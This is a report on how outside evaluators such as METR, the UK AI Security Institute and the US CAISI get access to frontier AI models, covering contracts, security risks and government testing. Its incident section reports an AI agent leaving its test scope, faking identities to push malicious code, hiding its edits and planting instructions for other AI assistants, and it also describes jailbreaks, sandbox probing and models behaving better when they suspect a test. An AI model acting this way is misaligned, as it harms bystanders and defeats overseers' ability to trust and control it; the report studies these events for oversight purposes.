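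A publication clause determines whether the developer may comment on a draft, remove secrets from it or block it. Agreements between companies and universities often give the company a month or two to object. If the clause sets no deadline, a developer that can't block a report could still delay it until people lost interest in the model.

Security duties specify how the evaluator must protect what it receives. METR requires physical security keys or similar devices for logging in, limits most services to approved computers and tests its defences at least once a year. Outside experts also advise it on security. METR (2026) still reported two incidents that year in a security update. In March attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint left exposed by mistake. METR believes the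 attackers got no sensitive information, but treated both incidents as near-misses.

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please that developer. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations and took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed around $71 million in six months of 2026. But developers give METR free use of their models, and it could hardly do its work without that access.

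A liability clause sets out who pays if something goes wrong, often up to a fixed maximum. An evaluator the size of METR could not compensate a leading developer for the loss of its most valuable secrets, whatever the clause required, so such a clause works mainly by encouraging the evaluator to be careful and buy insurance.

The governing-law clause sets which legal system's rules apply, and another clause names the court or private arbitrator that hears disputes. These clauses matter little when both parties are in the same country, but for an evaluator abroad they can determine whether suing is worth the cost.

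Finally, a termination clause lets one or both sides end the agreement, either after a breach or by giving notice. The duty of secrecy normally continues afterwards. The evaluator should care most about whether it may still publish what it has already found. If it may not, a developer can stop an unwelcome report by ending the agreement, even if it has no veto over publication.

### Why both sides keep their word

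Suppose that an evaluator could gain $G$ by breaking its promise, for example by selling a secret. Let $q$ be the probability that somebody finds out. If that happens, a court awards damages $L$ with probability $p$, and the evaluator loses its access from the next year on. Access is worth $V$ a year, and $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, is how much next year's access counts compared with this year's. The evaluator does better by keeping its word if

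$$G < q\left(pL + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}V\right)$$

The second term in the brackets is the total value of all future years. If $\delta = 0.9$, it comes to $9V$, so an evaluator certain to be caught would turn down a gain of $3V$ even if no court existed. If the evaluator thinks the access will probably end soon anyway, $\delta$ may fall to 0.5. The future years are then worth only $V$, and reputation alone no longer prevents the breach. A court that awards damages of $5V$ half the time would add $2.5V$ to the expected loss, bringing it to $3.5V$, and the evaluator would again turn down the gain.

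The same calculation applies to a developer considering hiding data from the evaluator or sending it a special version of a model. Here the weak point is $q$, because an evaluator may never find out about a document it wasn't shown, while a leaked report is easy to notice.

METR has a strong reason to protect its future access. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which compete with one another, and if it leaked one company's secrets, it could expect to lose access to all five. Its access has also grown with each piece of work. At Anthropic, METR reviewed a single risk report in 2025, sent one person to test the company's monitoring of its AI agents for three weeks in early 2026, and then began the eleven-week assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and gave METR access to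 their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought.

A developer that throws out a respected evaluator loses credibility with the public, its staff and governments, and may also break other commitments. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the accord doesn't oblige it to use METR. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture and is talking to other organisations, so it can replace one evaluator more easily than METR can replace a leading developer. Concern for its reputation therefore makes METR careful with secrets, but could also make it reluctant to offend developers.

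Courts matter most when one side no longer values the relationship. An employee about to leave METR, or a developer about to go bankrupt, has little future access or goodwill to lose. METR and Anthropic are both in California, so a judge there can order either of them to hand over documents or pay damages, and can enforce the order against their property. Criminal law adds the threat of prosecution, which a contract cannot. For example, American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

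Someone who wins a lawsuit against a party in another country may have to ask a court there to enforce the judgment, and that court may refuse. A thief who has moved to a country that won't extradite is out of reach. Suing a government is harder still, because states have broad immunity in one another's courts. Between rival states, $p$ can therefore be close to zero, which leaves only reputation and retaliation. Even a cooperative court can't make people forget a secret or ensure that every copy of a stolen file is deleted.

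### The dismissals at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI gave one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, three weeks to test its system for detecting misbehaviour by its own AI agents. OpenAI also brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of the company's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. METR published a detailed report in late August.

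On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), another Associated Press story, gives both sides. The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information.

Korbak said he was told he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was part of his job and that nobody gave him more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring and, according to a letter from the three researchers, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals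 "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain exactly what the researchers had done.

The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee can sincerely try to help an evaluator and still break a rule about confidential information, especially if the rule is vague or the company never said how it applied to METR. Without the details, outsiders can't tell whether the rule was reasonable or whether OpenAI applied it fairly.

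The effect on evaluators may be the same either way. The three researchers wrote in their letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company. Evaluators who interview staff rely on them to mention problems that nobody thought to ask about. An agreement can give METR the right to hold interviews, but employees who fear dismissal may answer only what they are asked.

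A developer could reduce this fear by writing down what staff may tell an evaluator and naming someone who can quickly approve doubtful cases. According to Сизов, Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. That is clearer than giving no instruction, but employees' trust in it will depend on how Anthropic treats the first person who shares something embarrassing.

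### RUSI's list of what can go wrong

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to replace case-by-case trust with a common set of rules. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven risks, drawing on three workshops and consultation with 39 experts in all, including people from AI companies and evaluators. The examples in the table come from the paper.

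| Risk | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or training another model on the outputs | OpenAI's suspicion that the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied its models this way |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | The Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets |
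| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model or its safety controls | WormGPT, a criminals' chatbot built on an open model |
| Safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards without changing the model | An email with hidden instructions that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material gets out by mistake | Meta's LLaMA model, whose weights appeared on BitTorrent after Meta gave them to approved researchers |
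| Credential compromise | Someone steals a login or key | Thieves' use of tokens from a chatbot supplier to take its clients' customer data |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after it should have ended | A folder that a contractor of Anthropic left open |

Any of these can lead to what RUSI calls weaponisation, in which someone uses the model to do real harm.

The framework's summary counts six types of access, which range from sending prompts to accessing the training data and the computers the model runs on. The detailed table has seven rows because it lists reading and changing the model's internals separately. An "Access–Risk Matrix" rates how severe each risk is for each type of access. For example, the framework links access to outputs and token probabilities with safety bypass, capability reconstruction and theft by copying. The ratings come from expert discussion, and Hurel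 and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

They also admit that their examples aren't necessarily about evaluators. Of the seven, only the LLaMA case involves a model that a developer had shared with outside researchers, and Meta had given them the weights. The list shows that such incidents happen to technology companies, but it shows little about how often evaluators cause them. METR's stolen key would have been a better example of credential compromise.

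The contractor example is also weaker than it sounds. According to a Business Insider report that Hurel and colleagues cite, the folder held guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's AI, and there was no evidence that anyone had misused it. The folder was badly configured, so the case fits accidental exposure at least as well as access persistence. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was also reported to have leaked through a contractor. That leak, if the reports are accurate, is closer to what developers fear because it involved a model rather than a list of websites.

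RUSI divides its remedies into technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. METR's arrangements include all three kinds, with login keys (technical), codenames (procedural) and redaction rights (contractual). Two of RUSI's principles are particularly relevant to outsiders, who should get only the access they need and have a set end date for it. Giving an evaluator employee-like access indefinitely fits badly with both. The framework would permit it if the benefit justified the risk, but someone would have to make that case and review it regularly.

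Google supported the project. As a developer that decides who gets access, Google has an interest in how others define a reasonable restriction. Hurel and colleagues state that the paper's views don't necessarily represent Google's. They limited the framework to evaluation companies and independent researchers. It excludes government regulators and law enforcement, so it doesn't cover testers who can classify their findings, compel a company to cooperate or claim immunity from a lawsuit.

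### The five questions for METR

METR's team works on Anthropic's premises with the company's laptops and tools, so Anthropic can in principle see much of what the team looks at. METR has less to hide than the makers of a secret benchmark, because it is mostly studying the company's own records. But Anthropic could use a record of which files METR opened to anticipate the findings of a critical report.

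METR can use Anthropic's documents, staff and internal data to learn how the company trains and uses its models, which it could not learn by prompting them through an API. However, METR is limited in what it can publish.

To prevent leaks, the developer relies on METR's promises, its internal security and the right to redact. The arrangement has nothing comparable to the enclave's encrypted memory or the download limit that Bau proposed for NDIF. A person who remembers a good idea for training a model can also leak it without copying any data.

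METR has no independent proof that the models and data are genuine. After its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, it conceded that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. More access does make cheating harder, because a false benchmark score would have to agree with the training records, the headcount and the memories of about fifteen interviewees. A developer would need many accomplices to fake all of that, though very few to leave out one awkward document.

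Anthropic can end the access. It would have to explain why, after promising publicly to provide it, but METR would be unable to stay.

### The argument for seeing what employees see

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. The main argument for this access is that a developer knows far more than any visitor, including relevant facts that testing the final model can't reveal, such as how training went wrong or how the company reached a decision. The gap between the public and private Risk Reports supports this argument, because METR could find it only by reading both.

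Amodei and Anthropic compare the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison omits the examiners' main advantage, which is that a bank can't tell them to leave because they are there by law.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some such employees. Gyges thinks that rules like those for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

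The criticism is strongest on the point that the company can revoke access, which the October terms don't change. The prediction that METR would go easy on the company is weaker. Within two months, METR had publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold and disclosed that the company had redacted most of the best evidence. A single disagreement doesn't prove independence, but an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have kept quiet about the disagreement and the redactions.

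Developers have their own objections to outside access. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator that visits several competitors could unintentionally spread ideas between them. RUSI adds that criminals seeking money or state-sponsored groups could exploit outsiders' access. These are reasons to choose evaluators carefully and limit how many people see each secret. They are weaker reasons to exclude evaluators altogether, since developers already show the same material to many employees.

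Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that private access doesn't go far enough. Auditors can check a company's accounts against established accounting standards, but research on how humans might lose control of AI has no such standards, and companies don't make claims about this risk in a form that anyone could simply confirm or refute. Researchers can develop standards only by arguing over evidence, which they can't do if only one team has it. On this view, METR's November report is a useful warning but contributes less to a science of risk than its eleven weeks of work might suggest.

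Embedded evaluators also don't help researchers whom no company has invited. Many of these researchers work through ordinary customer accounts. The usual terms of service forbid attempts to make a model misbehave, so a company can suspend a safety researcher for doing the same things as an attacker. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in a paper RUSI cites, proposed that developers offer a "safe harbour". A developer would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who report flaws responsibly. It would also promise not to close their accounts, with an independent way to decide who qualifies for that protection.

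Such a promise would place little burden on developers and would protect much useful black-box testing. It would not give researchers access to documents or internal systems, and it would not have protected Korbak, Wang or Balesni, who were employees. People in their position have to rely on employment law and any whistleblower protections that apply to them. A company can also withdraw a safe harbour it wrote before the next researcher arrives, just as it can withdraw METR's access.

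## The UK AI Security Institute: a government testing models built abroad

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has evaluated more than 30 advanced models, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, and has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. All four are American companies or belong to one. No British law requires them to take part, but they have given AISI closer access than most outside researchers get, including access to versions of models without their usual safeguards. In July 2026, one of those versions attacked a third party's software project from AISI's test machines.

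### From a summit promise to joint tests

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Several governments and leading developers agreed to cooperate on testing new models, but the agreement created no legal duties. Britain founded AISI the same month. By February 2024 AISI reported that it had begun testing models before their release. Its first technical results, in May, covered hacking, chemistry, biology, models' ability to work as agents, and the strength of their safeguards.

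In April 2024 AISI signed an agreement with its American counterpart, now called CAISI, to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. The two institutes published their first joint tests later that year, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (19 November) and on OpenAI's o1 (18 December). Both developers gave the institutes access for a limited period before release, but the results were published four weeks after Sonnet's release on 22 October and almost two weeks after o1's on 5 December. The tests could help the developers fix problems and warn the two governments about upcoming models, but the institutes had no power to license the models or delay their release.

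AISI's later agreements are voluntary too. It signed a research memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. Such a memorandum normally records what both sides intend but is not legally enforceable.

### What developers show AISI

No rule guarantees AISI a minimum time with a model before release. It had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Other testers sometimes get longer. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, and OpenAI released it on 17 November, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). That is 16 working days, fewer than the 20 that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate, but enough for OpenAI to correct a fault. SecureBio found that an early version with the outer filters off rarely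 refused requests for help evading biological screening, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every one. With only two days before launch, a tester might find the same fault but would probably not see it fixed in time.

Developers also let AISI switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and AISI can see the models' reasoning text. For a study in October 2026, its researchers had access to the complete chains of thought of eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

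AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (2025) credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing "non-public tooling and safeguard details". These make a short test more productive, because testers who know how a filter works can look for its weak points directly. In 2026 AISI also stress-tested the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own agents.

There is much less evidence that AISI has had access to models' internals. It does research on white-box methods, but the tests of closed models described below used outputs and reasoning text, not activations or gradients. AISI's researchers also wrote in October that they lacked information about how developers had trained the models.

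In an agent test, the model writes a command, a program on AISI's machines runs it inside a virtual machine, and the output goes back to the model, which writes the next command. As far as is publicly known, the weights stay with the developer throughout, so the developer could see AISI's test material. The 2024 enclave rehearsal with Anthropic was meant to solve this problem.

AISI publishes many of its results, often within days or weeks, but leaves out details that would help an attacker. Other national institutes and independent testers use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations.

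### Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and a harder network

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Mythos Preview model was too dangerous for general release. AISI was the only non-American body given access to evaluate its safety, according to CEPA, and published its evaluation within a week. Part of the evaluation used a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The security consultancy Airbus Protect (2026) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network from beginning to end, and that it succeeded in 30% of its attempts.

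A success rate of 30% is more alarming for a defender than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^5 \approx 0.83$$

Repeated attacks on a real network are not fully independent, since a failed one may alert the defenders. CEPA described the result as a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure, but a test on a simulated company network cannot show that. People who build simulated networks often plant a way in for the attacker to find, and a real network may not have an easy one.

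AISI later built Zero Energy, a range without that weakness. It simulates a company network whose design has gone through a security review, and nobody planted a route into it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) covers three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy, which AISI called its hardest range to date. This is better evidence about real networks than the Mythos Preview result, although an attacker with an ordinary account would also have to get past the safeguards.

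AISI also tests models' safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted relative of its Mythos models, to the public on 9 June 2026. That day Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (the staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses), described an attempt to get past the model's filters, in remarks quoted by The Stack, a technology news site. Within a few hours of getting access, Davies and a colleague, Giorgi Giglemiani, had a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes also got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task with tools. Davies called this "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", meaning one method that works on nearly any forbidden request.

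The dates imply that AISI had the model at least two days before the public did. Two people found a serious weakness in a few hours, but Anthropic can have had only a few days to respond before launch. Finding nothing in those few hours would have been weak evidence that the safeguards would hold against thousands of users trying for months.

### The attack from AISI's test machines

The July incident began as a routine comparison of an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had to solve a typical hacking challenge, such as retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also had the developers' cyber filters switched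 off.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the evaluation checked the agent's activity and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July.

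This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which the attacker hides malicious code in software that the target will later install. The agent, running on Mythos 5, looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent strangers messages and files, and planted hidden instructions where other people's AI coding assistants might read and follow them. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

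AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 from Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) were involved. This rate is a poor estimate of how often a fresh run would include unsanctioned actions, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

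AISI found no resulting harm, though some actions had limited effects outside the test. It accepted part of the blame. In some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the actions, because Mythos 5 also took them in runs with correct instructions.

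### Replaying the incident

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked whether the model had good grounds for this. If it had, the incident would mainly reflect a confusing test.

The AISI researchers used compaction, a standard procedure for long tasks. A model can process only so much text at once, so the software periodically has it summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers produced such a summary of the original record up to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. From each edited summary, they let the model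 continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator inventing the results of its commands so that nothing reached the internet. They also separately asked the model, given the same summary, whether the attack was in scope and would hurt anyone.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 edits, it still kept attacking in every run the researchers observed. When they added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

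Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it concluded that an AI agent was running the project because the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. A human programmer who uses the assistant would have the same file, so the file doesn't favour either explanation. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument and found that all of them supported the conclusion that let the task continue, a pattern they called "motivated reasoning". The term fits the one-sided errors, but the researchers had no information about the model's training, so their explanation that training had favoured finishing the task remains a hypothesis.

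Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how widespread the behaviour was. Each challenge had a permitted target, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
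| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The right-hand column matters for reading the low scores. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its reasoning mostly referred to obstacles such as being unable to open an account, so it might deliver one where attacking is easier. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its commands were made up.

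Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why Anthropic's newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training, or from the newer models recognising alignment tests more often and behaving accordingly. Mythos 5 raised the suspicion that it was being tested in only 2% of its runs, and the newer models did so much more often. AISI's researchers said they could not confidently credit the improvement to training. Anthropic is in a better position to investigate, because it knows how it trained each model.

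The study shows the benefit of deeper access. A customer who saw only the commands could have documented the attack but not the bad arguments for it. Järviniemi and colleagues thought they could not have understood the incident without the reasoning text, but they cautioned that such text comes from the model under investigation and is hard to verify.

### What an evaluator owes to bystanders

Discussions of outside access usually concern secrets that might pass between a developer and an evaluator, but the people on GitHub were neither, and they had not agreed to anything. An evaluator that asks for a model without safeguards takes over some of the developer's responsibility for what the model does. In July, AISI relied partly on luck and an alert maintainer.

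AISI conceded that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider. Its own research had given it reasons to reconsider. In April 2026 it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) had worked out AISI's name and the identity of a human operator, despite countermeasures. On 21 July, four days before the attack began, it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Both findings showed that agents would do things the test designers had not intended, though neither indicated that they would use fake identities on GitHub.

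AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring of tests, and changed how it designs evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber-defence body, helped, and most testing resumed that week. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI had also scanned about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.

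A clear instruction to stay inside the range would have been an easy precaution. Mythos 5 ignored such an instruction in three runs, which suggests that it would not have been enough. However, the researchers put that instruction in a summary, and a model might give it more weight in the main prompt. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. Removing internet access makes a test less realistic, because an agent without it can't do everything a human attacker can. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation.

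An evaluator also has to tell people when something goes wrong. AISI warned GitHub and contacted the people affected, then published a 35-page technical report within about a week of discovering the attack. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* criticises the failure itself but calls the report "admirably thorough". AISI and Anthropic shared the full records among a small number of researchers on each side and gave a larger group redacted copies. Both organisations had reasons to present the incident favourably, so AISI arranged for METR to review it independently.

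AISI stressed that the public can't get these models in the configurations it tested. But Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations without the filters built into Fable 5, according to iTnews, so some users may work under conditions closer to AISI's tests than the general public does.

### Why developers cooperate

AISI finds faults that developers want to fix. According to CEPA, it found more than a dozen vulnerabilities related to biological weapons in GPT-5, and OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025. AISI has hired staff from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, which helps companies trust its competence. Government institutes can also use national security information that companies don't have. A developer can test whether its model explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but it may not know which details the security services consider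 most sensitive.

Outside testing also makes a developer's claims more believable. When Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, sceptics could dismiss this as marketing, but AISI's result gave them a reason to take it seriously. Developers get this credibility only if AISI is willing to publish bad news too, so they have to accept some embarrassment.

The third reason is that an American company takes less political risk by sharing a model with the British government than with most other governments. Britain is a close US ally and belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of five English-speaking countries. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA in the summer of 2026 that the institute's partnership with the US government was "very robust", but by September that looked too optimistic.

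### Criticism, and a law that has not arrived

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI "has no legal power to compel companies to share models". They think highly of the institute's work but argue that it can no longer take early access for granted. They recommend that it do more to support private testing firms and build up its own research, so that it remains useful if it loses access.

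Because access is voluntary, a developer can also hold back the model it is most worried about, or hand it over too late for a proper examination. AISI's published results may therefore come disproportionately from companies that expect to do reasonably well, and readers can learn little from them about a company that declines to take part.

Because the details are secret, nobody outside AISI and OpenAI can judge how serious the GPT-5 vulnerabilities were or how well OpenAI fixed them. The two organisations have good reason not to publish a working method for getting help with a biological weapon, but the same secrecy would also hide a weak test or a poor repair, so the public has to trust them both. AISI's free software and published methods partly address this problem by letting other people run similar tests on models they can access.

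AISI has not asked for more power over developers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute does not seek to impose requirements on them and wants to work with them on practices that could later become formal standards. This approach has some merit, because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to give AISI details of their safeguards, and a company under legal compulsion might hand over only what the law specified. But an institute with legal powers could still ask for voluntary help, and without those powers AISI has no recourse if the help stops.

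The Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's planned laws, repeated the aim but named no bill. As of 17 November 2026, AISI still had no right to demand a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that only legislation could change this. In a speech at the United Nations on 22 September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. This suggests that standards will come first and a law giving AISI the right to test is not imminent.

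### Who controls an AISI test

The developer controls the machines that run the model, and AISI controls those that run the simulated network and the agent's tools. Either side can stop a test, as AISI did in July when it terminated every run within an hour.

AISI can remove safeguards, read complete reasoning text and learn how filters work, which is much more than a customer can do. It has less insight into how a company trains its models and makes decisions than METR had at Anthropic.

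The developer's weights are fairly safe because AISI doesn't appear to hold them. Details of safeguards and unreleased models are more exposed. To protect them, the developer relies on its agreement with AISI and on the discipline of AISI's staff, civil servants who can face criminal penalties for some disclosures. AISI's test questions have weaker protection because they pass through the developer's systems.

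AISI mostly has to trust the developer's claim about which model it is testing. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models for sabotage of safety research and found no confirmed case. One of the four was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, which may differ from the version Anthropic later released.

The developer can end the access at any time, and in practice the US government can too. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. The administration reversed its request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

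## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: testing American and Chinese models

CAISI is part of NIST, which belongs to the US Commerce Department. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. American companies let CAISI test their closed models under voluntary agreements, as they do with AISI. CAISI has also tested Chinese models, most of which required no agreement because they are open-weight.

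### From the first agreements to classified testing

The centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and the institute planned to work with the UK's AISI to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

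The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the following month, also directed it to evaluate Chinese models, including for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Having both jobs gives the agency some incentive to find that American models are better.

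On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes what CAISI gets:

- It can test models before release and again afterwards. The second round can show whether the public version behaves like the one it tested.
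- Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or no safeguards.
- Tests can take place in classified settings. This lets evaluators use questions that contain state secrets, which they could not send to an ordinary API.
- Staff from other agencies can take part, and a group of government specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce regularly gives feedback.

The announcement doesn't mention a minimum testing time, a power to delay a release, or who holds the weights during a classified test. Press reports said CAISI had removed documentation about its agreements, and in August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department why.

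By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It had published about five. Two were the joint tests with AISI in 2024, and the other three covered Chinese models. CAISI therefore seems to have published no stand-alone evaluation of a closed American model since 2024, although American models appear in the Chinese reports for comparison. Secrecy makes sense before a model is released but is harder to justify once it is on sale.

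### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting technology executives to the signing, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up the following process:

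1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
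4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. The threshold in the order concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. CAISI does not appear in the order, though the agencies have to consult NIST's director.

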